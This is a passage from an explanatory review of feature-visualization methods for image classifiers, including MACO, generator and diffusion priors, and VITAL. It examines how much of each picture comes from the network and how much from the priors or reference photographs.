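Nguyen and colleagues interpret the common version of the penalty on large pixel values as a Gaussian prior in which all pixels are independent and equally variable. For a linear unit, this penalty therefore limits only the image's contrast and leaves the pattern of the weights intact, including any noise. Other versions use a higher power of the pixel values, so they act mainly on extreme values.

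Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty sums the squares of these differences, a sudden step in brightness from 0 to 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while the same change spread evenly over ten steps adds only 10. The search therefore tends to replace sudden changes with gradual ones. This removes noise, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties also discourage real edges, which are sudden changes too.

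Blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect. If r is the blur, Nguyen and colleagues write each step as

x ← r(x) + η ∂a/∂x.

Suppose r keeps 99 per cent of the low frequency and 50 per cent of the high frequency, the step size η is 1, and the gradient is constant at w = (1, 5). The low frequency then settles at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the high frequency at 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. A Gaussian prior with variances of 100 and 2 would give exactly the same result, so the researcher's choice of blur implied a prior without the researcher writing one down. A bilateral filter also smooths an image, but it damages the edges less than blurring does.

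Random shifts, rotations and changes of size require the picture to keep activating the unit after small changes, rather than penalising any picture directly. For a linear unit, averaging over shifts is equivalent to averaging shifted copies of its weights. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next, a one-pixel shift reverses every sign, so the average of the original and shifted weights is zero. A wave 100 pixels long keeps more than 99.9 per cent of its strength under the same averaging. Shifts can therefore suppress fine noise without using any statistics from photographs. Using them assumes that a small movement shouldn't change what a picture shows. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a rule against high frequencies.

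Most of these rules apply to small neighbourhoods of pixels and don't require the whole picture to make sense. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a "bell pepper" picture made with these rules may contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only local clues such as shiny green skin. The search could also cause the repetition, since adding another piece is easier than making a distant part of the picture fit the first one. One remedy is to favour changes near the centre of the picture. If a single pepper then appears in the middle, its skin is still good evidence about the network, but its position isn't because the remedy favours the centre.

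Another rule keeps the picture close to a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and penalises distance from it, measured either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. When distance was measured in pixels, faint patterns appeared across the whole picture. When it was measured in an early or intermediate layer, the method strengthened details of the photograph that already raised the target. With a very deep layer, objects appeared that were not in the photograph. The photograph was the same in each case, so the differences came from the choice of where to measure distance. Measuring distance in a layer makes this rule harder to separate from the network than a blur, because the network's weights determine which changes count as large.

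The survey by Nguyen and colleagues also shows side by side the results of seven methods, each using a different prior to produce pictures for output classes of CaffeNet. The pictures clearly differ in colour, sharpness and arrangement. The network's weights can't explain these differences because they are the same throughout. However, the methods also differ in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priors.

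### The 2017 recipe

The pictures in *Feature Visualization* are a useful example because the article gives their settings in full. Unless the article notes otherwise, they all come from the following procedure.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Coordinates for the search | Fourier waves, with colours decorrelated |
| Number of steps | 2,560 |
| Optimiser | Adam, with a learning rate of 0.05 |
| First transformation in each step | Add a border of 16 pixels |
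| Second | Shift by up to 16 pixels |
| Third | Resize by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 |
| Fourth | Rotate by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 |
| Fifth | Shift again by up to 8 pixels |
| Sixth | Cut off the border |

None of these values depends on the unit under study. Several serve engineering purposes, such as the border, which prevents artefacts at the edges. Others affect what the picture shows. For example, if a unit responds only to lines within one degree of vertical, its picture is still chosen for how strongly it activates the unit on average over rotations of up to five degrees either way.

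In the first row of the table, the search adjusts the amount of each wave instead of adjusting pixels, and Olah and colleagues rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. Similarly, they apply a matrix factorisation, the Cholesky decomposition, to the colour correlations from the training set to replace red, green and blue with three uncorrelated coordinates.

Write the new coordinates as z and the picture as x = Az, with A chosen so that AAᵀ = Σ. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg. A step of size η in z therefore changes the picture by

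ηAAᵀg = ηΣg.

For a linear unit, g equals w, so the search moves in the direction of Σw. The change of coordinates therefore produces the same mixture of weights and photographs as the Gaussian prior, without using a penalty.

Adam complicates this because it divides each coordinate's steps by the recent size of that coordinate's gradients. Its first step therefore moves every coordinate by the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In the two-wave example, the standard deviations are 10 and 1, so the first step changes the picture by 0.5 and 0.05, and the weights determine only the sign of each change.

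### Faster, or to a different place?

Olah and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only sped up their search or also changed which peak it reached.

An example with a single peak shows why the answer depends on when the search stops. Let the target be w·x − ½|x|², again with w = (1, 5). Its peak is at (1, 5) in any coordinates. A search in pixels from zero increases both parts at the same rate, so the high frequency is always five times as strong as the low one. In the rescaled coordinates, each step is

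x ← x + ηΣ(w − x).

With η = 0.01 and variances of 100 and 1, the search goes as follows:

| Steps in the rescaled coordinates | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.00 |

After ten steps the picture is mostly low frequency, and after a thousand it matches the picture that the pixel search would reach. The change of coordinates has altered only the path the search takes, but a researcher who stops after ten steps publishes a different picture. If the target has several peaks, the new path can also end at a different peak.

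Evidence from real networks doesn't settle which explanation is right. Olah and colleagues found that their pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not yet reached a peak. They also found that the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other rule, but both explanations predict this. *Feature Accentuation* more confidently attributes the pictures' more natural look to a change in the basins of attraction. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to run both searches until they stopped changing, which the longer runs suggest could take a very large number of steps.

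In practice the coordinates contribute to the picture, whether they affect which peak is reached or which parts of the picture develop first. The difference may not matter much for the question of where a picture's content comes from, because researchers publish pictures from a fixed number of steps. Olah and colleagues report that changing the coordinates gave quite different pictures, though they warn that a fair comparison is hard because each set of coordinates may need its own settings.

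### MACO: a spectrum taken from photographs

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer classifiers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method with a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. On average, the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The researchers didn't see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that in very deep networks, high frequencies eventually get through even when the waves are rescaled.

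Their solution, MACO, takes the strength of the waves out of the search altogether. Each wave has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E|F(x)| over photographs.

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture, τ is a random transformation, and E is an average. The search starts with random phases, as in the algorithm in the conference version by Fel and colleagues, and runs for 256 steps. It uses two transformations instead of the ten in the code library for *Feature Visualization*. One adds noise to the pixels, and the other crops the picture to a random part, about a quarter of it on average, and enlarges that part.

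MACO also produces a transparency mask. It adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel during the search, and areas with a low total are faded in the displayed image. The mask doesn't affect the search itself.

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with research on human vision, which they say shows that people recognise objects by phase rather than magnitude. The research is more mixed than that. The title of one of the five works they cite, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude).

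### Does MACO depend only on the network?

Fel and colleagues object to learned priors because such a prior is a second model, whose contribution cannot be separated from the network's. They write that methods that penalise high frequencies or use random transformations are faithful because "they only depend on the model under study". They present MACO as a method of this kind, with minimal priors and no parametric model of images.

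Taken literally, this can't be true of MACO, because the magnitudes come from photographs. For a linear unit, it is possible to say exactly what they contribute. Let |W_k| and θ_k be the magnitude and phase of wave k in the unit's weights. Apart from a constant factor, the activation is

Σ_k r_k |W_k| cos(φ_k − θ_k),

which is highest when φ_k = θ_k for every wave. The finished picture has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of the photographs. The values |W_k|, which say how sensitive the unit is to each wave, have no effect on it. If the average magnitudes in photographs are 10 and 1, the picture has strengths of 10 and 1 whether the weights are (1, 5) or (1, 500). The Gaussian prior would at least have given a different picture in the two cases.

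If |W_k| is zero, wave k still appears at full strength because the rule requires it. Its phase doesn't affect the activation, so it stays at its random starting value. Some of the detail in a MACO picture may therefore come from photographs and the random seed rather than the unit, though the transparency mask may hide part of that detail. In a deep network the waves interact, so the network's sensitivity to them can still affect the result, but not their total strengths.

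In defence of the claim, an average over a large set of photographs contains very little about any particular object. MACO uses the same magnitudes for every class, so whatever makes one picture show a shark and another an obelisk has to come from the network, apart from chance variation between runs. The magnitudes can explain what the pictures have in common, such as their overall balance between broad shapes and fine detail. MACO seems much closer to a hand-made prior than to an image generator, but "minimal" describes it better than "only". A direct test would keep the network and the starting phases the same and take the magnitudes from different images, such as line drawings. The published ablation, which removes parts of MACO one at a time, doesn't include this test.

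The constraint can also hide features that the network uses. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal spurious features, accidental clues that the network has learned to rely on. If a classifier relies on an unusually strong fine texture across the whole image, MACO can't show that texture at its full strength.

### How well the pictures score

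Fel and colleagues compared 500 pictures per method, each for one ImageNet class, on two vision transformers and a deep convolutional network. They used activations inside a network to measure how far each picture was from real photographs of its class. The distances ranged from 1,097 to 1,473 for MACO and from 1,815 to 1,837 for the Fourier method. On FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, MACO was only 2 to 8 per cent better. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97 per cent of MACO pictures and 20 to 64 per cent of Fourier ones.

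The first two measures give better scores to pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO builds in one property of photographs, their average spectrum. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of the comparison because such priors would score well automatically. The same objection applies to MACO, though less strongly. The test with other classifiers is better evidence that the pictures contain features of the class, since the average spectrum doesn't favour any class.

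The ablation gives a clearer idea of where the improvement comes from. It uses one of the transformers, FlexiViT, and its distances aren't on the same scale as those above. Lower values are better for the first two measures.

| Version | Distance from class photographs | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Also without the crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
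| Also without the noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method, complete | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

The fourth and sixth rows compare the two methods without transformations, so the main difference between them is the fixed spectrum. The spectrum reduces the distance by only 4 per cent and makes FID slightly worse. Most of MACO's advantage in this table comes with the added crops and noise. The fixed spectrum may work well with them, but the table has no row for the Fourier method with the same crops and noise, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the spectrum.

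The transformations also account for most of the loss in class score, from 11.7 to 5.05. Fel and colleagues see a general trade-off, in which pictures closer to natural images don't necessarily maximise the score. The crops can also affect content. In *Feature Accentuation*, small crops made details better defined, but using only small crops filled pictures with tiny invented objects. Object size may therefore depend partly on crop size.

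### The human study and later ratings

To find out whether the pictures help people, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 participants online and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who performed significantly below chance. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each. They had to choose the copy that would activate a class output more. One group saw Fourier pictures for that output, a second saw MACO pictures with the mask, a third saw MACO pictures without it, and a control group saw no pictures of the output. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on three networks.

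Both MACO groups did better than the others. Their odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times the control group's with the mask and 2.5 times without it, and about 1.5 and 1.9 times the Fourier group's. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer to 75 per cent. The Fourier group didn't differ significantly from the control group, and neither did the two MACO groups from each other.

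These results show that MACO pictures were more useful for this task, but not that they contain more from the network. Each output stood for a class with a familiar name, such as broccoli or hot dog, and participants weren't told the names. A picture that let them guess "broccoli" would help them see which square covered the broccoli, whether the picture was recognisable because of the network's weights or because the spectrum made it easier to read. A group that saw only the class name would have helped separate these explanations.

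The later paper *Feature Accentuation* uses MACO's combination of crops and noise, but spreads the crops evenly over the picture instead of concentrating them near the centre. After testing several ways to represent the image, it recommends ordinary Fourier coordinates rather than MACO's for most uses.

Zhou and colleagues tested MACO on 100 randomly chosen features from inside DINOv3, a recent vision model. They adjusted each method to reach similar activations, and four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea. MACO averaged 1.92, while Zhou and colleagues' own method, which relies on a learned prior, averaged 2.92. A learned prior is good at producing clear pictures, so the ratings can't be used to tell which method shows more of the network.

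Zhou and colleagues also report that activation maximisation, for which MACO was their only example, often produced high-frequency artefacts. This is odd, because MACO holds every frequency at its average strength in photographs. Either the artefacts were of some other kind or the version they ran differed from the original, so the low rating is weak evidence against MACO itself.

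## What does a second model or a set of reference photographs put into the picture?

Rules such as smoothness or a fixed spectrum describe photographs only roughly, and a picture can satisfy all of them without showing anything recognisable. Several teams have therefore taken their assumptions about photographs from a second trained model, or directly from photographs of the thing they want to see. The contents of their pictures are usually much easier to recognise. But a dog in one of these pictures could come from the network being studied or from the second model or photographs, which also contain information about dogs.

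### Searching through a generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. If z is the code, the picture is x = G(z). To use a generator as a prior, researchers place it in front of the network under study, freeze the weights of both, and search for a code instead of pixel values. At each step the program computes how the pixels should change to raise the activation, then works backwards through the generator to find how the code should change. The chain rule gives

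∂a/∂z = Jᵀ ∂a/∂x,

where the table J records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. If no change in the code can produce some change in the picture, J cancels that part of the network's gradient. The search can reach only pictures that the generator can draw.

Suppose a picture x has two parts, and a linear unit responds to them with weights w = (3, 4). The search maximises the unit's activation minus a penalty of ½|x|², which limits the contrast. Without a generator, it ends at (3, 4), where the activation is 25. If a generator can draw only the first part, so that x = (z, 0), the search maximises 3z − ½z². This peaks at z = 3, so the finished picture is (3, 0), with an activation of 9. The picture doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to the second part, and it would be exactly the same if the weights were (3, 0) or (3, −100).

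For any linear generator x = Gz with the penalty ½|z|² on the code, the best code is Gᵀw and the picture is

x* = GGᵀw.

This has the same form as Σw, the result for the Gaussian prior, with GGᵀ in place of the covariance of natural images. It can mislead in the same way, and sometimes more badly. Suppose the generator always draws birds and branches together, so that raising the code by 1 adds 1 of bird and 0.8 of branch. The unit's weights are (1, −0.5), so a branch lowers its activation. The best code is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the picture is (0.6, 0.48), a bird on a branch. A viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that branches help to activate the unit.

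Some researchers restrict the images on purpose. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes a search for pictures that activate units in the top convolutional layer of a face classifier. The generator is StyleGAN2, which here produces only faces, and a penalty keeps its input code near the centre of its range, where the faces are most typical. The researchers present this as an exception to the usual aim of adding as little bias as possible. The choice is sensible for a face classifier, but every result will be a face whatever the unit responds to, so only the differences between the faces can be informative.

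### The generator networks of 2016

The best-known work of this kind is *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), by the three researchers who wrote the 2019 survey and two colleagues. They again targeted CaffeNet, which reduces a picture to 4,096 activations at one of its upper layers. The team trained a generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from those 4,096 numbers. Training rewarded the generator for staying close to the original photograph and for producing pictures that a second network could not tell from real ones. The researchers then searched for 4,096 numbers from which the generator would produce a picture that activates the target unit. A small penalty and a limit on the size of the numbers kept them in a range that produces realistic pictures.

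The generator and CaffeNet learned from the same collection of photographs, so either could be the source of a realistic pepper. The generator also works from a summary of a picture taken from one of CaffeNet's layers. If CaffeNet discards some detail before that layer, the generator has to fill it in with whatever was typical in training. The generator is therefore a prior that partly reflects CaffeNet, the network it is supposed to help explain.

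In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues judge these pictures to have more natural colours and more realistic overall structure than those of the seven earlier methods, though they call this judgment subjective. The 2016 paper also includes 120 pictures chosen at random, which guards against the selection common elsewhere. But the pictures have little variety and resemble the nine validation photographs that most activate each unit.

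That resemblance may arise because the search found what the unit responds to, or because the generator made it hard to reach anything unlike its training photographs. A few results count against the strongest form of the second explanation. When the team activated the units for castles and candles together, they got something like a castle on fire. Activating the units for pianos and candles together gave a candle standing on a piano.

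The captioning example in the survey is more informative, because the pictures lack something the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. ImageNet contains many birds, so the generator's limits probably don't explain their absence. The captioner apparently didn't need a bird to produce the caption, since it also gave the same kind of caption to a real photograph after the researchers had edited the bird out.

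A follow-up by much the same group, Plug and Play Generative Networks, replaced the hand-made limits on the code with a learned prior and added noise to make the pictures more varied. Each step becomes

z ← z + ε₁ ∂log p(y|z)/∂z + ε₂ ∂log p(z)/∂z + noise,

where p(y|z) is the network's probability for the target and p(z) says how typical the code is. The 2016 method fits the same formula with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 and no noise. The values ε₁ and ε₂ only scale the two pushes within one step, so they don't give the shares of the network and the prior in the finished picture.

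### Networks trained on damaged photographs

The team behind the 2016 method also tested whether their generator makes everything look good. They trained one version of CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs that had been cut up, another on blurred photographs and a third on photographs with swapped colour channels. The pictures generated for the network trained on blurred photographs often lacked sharp textures and fine detail, and those for the network trained on swapped colours showed the swapped colours. If the generator had supplied all the realism, it should have repaired this damage. The researchers conclude that the prior is "not so strong that it always generates beautiful images".

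This is good evidence that the network can override the generator on sharpness and colour, because the researchers changed the network's training and kept the method the same. They present the results as captioned pictures rather than measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The test is also less informative about ordinary networks. If a network was trained on blurred photographs and the generator on sharp ones, the sharpness of the picture shows which of them had more influence on it. But an ordinary network and a generator trained on the same photographs have both learned that peppers are glossy and sharks have fins, so the gloss on a pepper could come from either.

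The same generator also produced recognisable pictures for networks trained on other material. One of these networks classified photographs of places. Others used a different design, LRCN, which combines a convolutional network with a part that handles sequences. The team used these to recognise activities in videos and write captions. Nobody had trained the generator on labelled places or activities, so the choice of scene must depend on the target network. Nguyen and colleagues take the results as a sign that the generator works beyond ImageNet. That seems fair, but the pictures still would not show a preference that the generator cannot draw, as in the example with (3, 4).

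### Can a comparison cancel out the generator?

Researchers have objected for years that with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the model and what from the prior. Olah and colleagues warned of this in *Feature Visualization* (2017), and Nguyen and colleagues concede it in their survey. Fel and colleagues gave it as the reason for avoiding such priors in MACO (2023), and *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists it as a key drawback of generative models.

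*Diffexplainer* (2024) makes the stronger claim that pictures from the 2016 method reflect the generator's training data "rather than the features used to classify". The experiments with damaged photographs suggest that this isn't entirely true, because the network trained on blurred photographs didn't produce the same sharp pictures as the others. The criticism also applies to *Diffexplainer*'s own method, which relies on a generator with its own training data.

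One reply is that a fixed generator cancels out in a comparison, just as MACO's fixed spectrum can't explain why one picture shows a shark and another an obelisk. The linear formula supports this. With the same generator, the pictures for two units differ by

GGᵀ(w₁ − w₂),

which is zero if the units are identical. Apart from chance variation between runs, a difference between the pictures therefore does show that the units differ.

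But the formula also shows that the generator still filters the difference. With the generator that draws birds and branches together, a unit that responds only to birds produces the picture (1, 0.8), and a unit that responds only to branches produces (0.8, 0.64). Both pictures show the same bird on the same branch at slightly different contrast, even though the units have nothing in common. Similar pictures are therefore weak evidence that two units are alike, and a visible difference between pictures may not reflect the difference that matters between the units.

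Comparing whole networks is harder still. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a prior may favour one network over another, and this is a real possibility with a generator trained on CaffeNet's activations. Networks of different designs also often need different search settings to produce their best pictures. Adjusting the settings for each network means that the settings differ as well as the networks, but using the same settings for all may make one network look worse because they don't suit it.

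The reply is most convincing for closely matched pairs, such as two networks that differ only in their training photographs. *DiG-IN* (2023) instead pairs two versions of the same picture. It starts from a picture of an object and uses a diffusion model to search for one version that raises a unit's activation and another that lowers it. Penalties keep the object nearly unchanged but let the background vary. Differences between the two versions are good evidence about what affects the unit. However, because the penalties limit those differences mostly to the background, the pair can't show whether the object matters more.

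### Diffusion models and their prompts

Diffusion models make a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps, usually following a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* adjusts the numbers that normally encode the prompt until the picture activates the chosen target. These numbers need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a later method from largely the same researchers, searches for readable words instead.

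The program gives BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, a sentence with some words missing. It adjusts a list of numbers placed before the sentence, which changes the words BERT fills in. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, draws the completed prompt, and the classifier under study scores the picture. The gradient of that score passes back through all three models to the list of numbers. Because the search works through words, it will have trouble finding anything people have no word for, such as a particular fine texture.

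Carnemolla and colleagues compared their prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes, using a robust version of ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier. For half the classes, a published dataset had labeled important features as part of the object ("core"). For the other half, it had labeled them as incidental ("spurious"), such as typical surroundings. The scores below are the average number of pictures out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

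| Prompt for Stable Diffusion | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from *Diffexplainer* | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| Words found by DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

The first row is a useful control for what the diffusion model contributes by itself, because nobody consulted the classifier when writing the prompts, although Carnemolla and colleagues present it only as a baseline for prompting. For the core classes, the search through the classifier added only 1.5 pictures in 100, so what Stable Diffusion had already learned about the class was nearly enough. A convincing tiger in such a picture is therefore little evidence about this classifier in particular. The search made more difference for the spurious classes, where it added 20 pictures in 100, but this gain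 is uncertain because there were only 15 such classes and the scores varied greatly among them.

In one of their checks, Carnemolla and colleagues repeated the drawing step three times for eight classes and got very similar scores each time. This rules out much of the chance variation, but a diffusion model that always adds the same background would also give similar scores.

In another check, they planted a wrong word at the start of the search, for example "lion" when the target was the tiger class. The average score was 76.8 with the planted word and 75.4 without it. For the patio class, an ordinary search moved from "head" and "book" through "house" and "courtyard" to "patio". The researchers conclude that the classifier corrects biases from BERT and Stable Diffusion. The result shows that the first word hardly matters, but both conditions used the same Stable Diffusion model, so the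 test can't measure what that model contributes to the pictures.

In a third check, Carnemolla and colleagues tested the written reports that DEXTER produces from its pictures with the help of another language model. They added visual cues from each report to the plain prompt with the class name. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with gains in 20 of the 30 classes. For "space bar", the cues were grid layouts of framed artworks and black-and-white imagery, and the score rose from 6 to 57. The classifier may respond to grids that resemble a keyboard, or the extra words may only have kept Stable Diffusion from drawing the wrong kind of bar. Testing prompts with the cues but without the class name would help decide between these explanations.

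DEXTER comes closest to changing the network while keeping the diffusion model fixed in an experiment with faces. The researchers trained classifiers to tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each age group, while the other overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one. DEXTER then produced 50 pictures for each target and a report on possible bias. People who knew how the training sets had been made rated the reports about 4 out of 5 on average. Since the diffusion model was the same throughout, a consistent difference between the reports would be evidence about the classifiers. The ratings measure that difference only indirectly, because they cover the whole chain of models and the raters already knew the right answer.

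*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to the image-making model itself, a diffusion model. The search changes the model's compressed version of a picture, at one chosen step of the noise removal, to raise the activation of a feature inside the model. It starts from a picture that the model made while the researchers were strengthening that feature. The method no longer needs an outside generator, but the starting image is again a concern. Content in the result may have been there before the search began, although in this case the feature helped to put it there.

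### VITAL: reference photographs instead of a generator

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses reference photographs instead of a second model. To picture a class, it takes 50 random training photographs of that class and records the activations they produce in several layers of the network. It then starts with a picture made of random values and adjusts it until its activations in every channel have a distribution similar to that of the photographs.

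Suppose a channel covers only three positions and its activations in the generated picture are (5, 1, 3). Its activations in two reference photographs are (0, 8, 2) and (4, 2, 10). VITAL sorts each reference list from lowest to highest, which gives (0, 2, 8) and (2, 4, 10), and averages them to get (1, 3, 9). It then matches these averages to the generated picture's activations by rank, so the target activations are (9, 1, 3). The search reduces the average squared difference from these targets. Here it would raise the first activation and leave the others unchanged.

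Matching channel activity to that in real photographs discourages the repetition common in other methods. If a channel for eyes is strongly active at only a few positions in real photographs, filling the frame with eyes makes the match worse. The method also uses hand-made priors, including random shifts and a small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

For units inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. These patches may often include something irrelevant, such as grass behind animals with pointed ears, so VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target unit. It calculates the scores by dividing the target unit's activation among the units below it, layer by layer. If the ear and the grass both have an activation of 5 but their relevance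 scores are 0.8 and 0, the search matches values of 4 and 0, which leaves out the grass.

VITAL's main class pictures don't use relevance scores. The quantity VITAL minimises contains the activation differences and the hand-made penalties, but no class score. So the weights leading into the class output don't affect the search, and the class enters only through the choice of photographs. The resulting picture shows what the network detects in photographs of ostriches, for example, which may differ from what raises its "ostrich" score.

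Görgün and colleagues tried relevance scores on classes. With the scores, the image for agaric, a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and its colour, while the image without them showed more of the mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret the pictures and how faithful the pictures are to the network's reasoning. Their main results use the pictures that are easier to interpret.

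### Results and the 58-person study

The ResNet50 comparison includes CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text and had no part in making the images being compared. DeepInversion is another method that uses statistics of real photographs, but it also raises the class score. A lower FID is better.

| Pictures | ResNet50 gives the intended class | FID | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
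| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures almost as often as real photographs, and about five times as often as MACO's. For one vision transformer, it recognised VITAL's pictures slightly more often than the real ones (68.2 per cent against 64.8 per cent). Matching the average of 50 photographs may emphasise the typical features of a class more than a single photograph does.

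MACO's low score on ResNet50 itself is surprising because MACO works by raising the score of the intended class. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features cause the classifier's errors. It labelled MACO's image of a Maltese dog a silky terrier, with coral reef ranked second. MACO also maximises its target on random crops, so the classifier may respond differently to the whole picture.

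The CLIP scores should also be treated with some caution. Görgün and colleagues found that people could read larger MACO pictures more easily, but CLIP recognised only 1.6 per cent of them.

Their study with 58 participants had three parts. In the first, people saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture fitted it. In the second, they rated how well pictures for inner units matched real image patches that activate those units. In the third, they described pictures in their own words, and a language model measured how close the descriptions were to the class names. VITAL did best in all three parts, and its median similarity in the third was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

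The second part favours VITAL by design, because participants judged its pictures against the same kind of patches that the method had used as references. The third part is a better test of whether people can recognise the pictures, but it doesn't show whether the network or the photographs make them recognisable. A further test, with 42 participants, used the same type of task as Fel and colleagues' study. For inner units, participants chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL and 89 per cent with MACO.

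### How much do the references supply?

Görgün and colleagues varied the references while keeping the network and method the same, which is the kind of comparison needed here.

| References for each class | ResNet50 gives the intended class | FID | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training photographs | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| 5 training photographs | 99.5% | 40.3 | 57.6% |
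| Test photographs | 99.3% | 65.9 | 61.6% |
| With 5 photographs from outside the class | 99.97% | 72.7 | 61.0% |
| With 10 from outside | 99.8% | 86.7 | 56.2% |
| With 20 from outside | 99.9% | 113.3 | 47.3% |

Including twenty photographs from outside the class among the references reduced CLIP's recognition of the pictures by 19 percentage points and nearly doubled the FID, but ResNet50's classifications hardly changed. The references can therefore greatly change how recognisable a picture is, with little effect on whether the network under study assigns it to the right class. Görgün and colleagues emphasise that even with contaminated references, the pictures remain better than those of earlier methods. That is true of the CLIP scores, but most of the references still showed the right class.

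The results with test photographs suggest that VITAL doesn't depend on the exact photographs from which the network learned. An experiment with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, suggests the same. In that experiment, CLIP recognised 78.3 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 11.4 per cent of the Fourier ones. But in both cases the references still belonged to the class that the picture was supposed to show.

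Görgün and colleagues mention the most informative check only briefly. When they chose references without regard to class or activation, the pictures lost coherence and gave no meaningful insight. They call this analysis preliminary and give no figures, but the method's formula predicts the result, because the main version of VITAL gets its information about which class to show only from the references.

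The references have a similar role for units that respond to several unrelated things. One channel in ResNet50 responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, and MACO produced a single picture for it. Görgün and colleagues sorted the reference patches into groups and made a separate picture from each, one of burritos and one of dogs. The channel's response to both comes from the network, but the choice of patches determines which one appears in the picture.

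The network still affects what these pictures show, because VITAL matches the photographs only through the network's activations. A detail that doesn't affect the activations in the matched layers can't guide the search. When Görgün and colleagues matched only early layers, they got mostly colours and textures, and deeper layers added shapes and structure. The references constrain exact positions less, because sorting the activations discards their locations. Görgün and colleagues blame the matching method for a loss of local detail, and for unrealistic structure in pictures such as a Persian cat and a husky.

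## How can one test what the network itself contributed?

The experiments on VITAL varied the reference photographs and kept the network the same. To measure the network's contribution, researchers have to change the network instead and keep the starting image, target, rules and search settings the same. They can replace its weights with random numbers, train it on different photographs or train it by a different method.

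### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In an untrained control, researchers run the same procedure on a network with the same wiring but random weights. Anything that still appears in the picture can't depend on what the trained network learned.

The idea comes from tests of saliency maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that matter most to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of the classifier Inception-V3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down, until no learned weights remained. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

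Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map of a bird whether the weights were trained or random. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network, gave very similar pictures. A map can therefore trace a bird convincingly just because the photograph contains the bird's outline.

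For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers measured change. With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the maps also scored as similar on measures that ignored plus and minus signs. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

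The choice of data matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as well as plain gradients did. A network trained on the same pictures for a different task could likewise serve as a second control for dream images.

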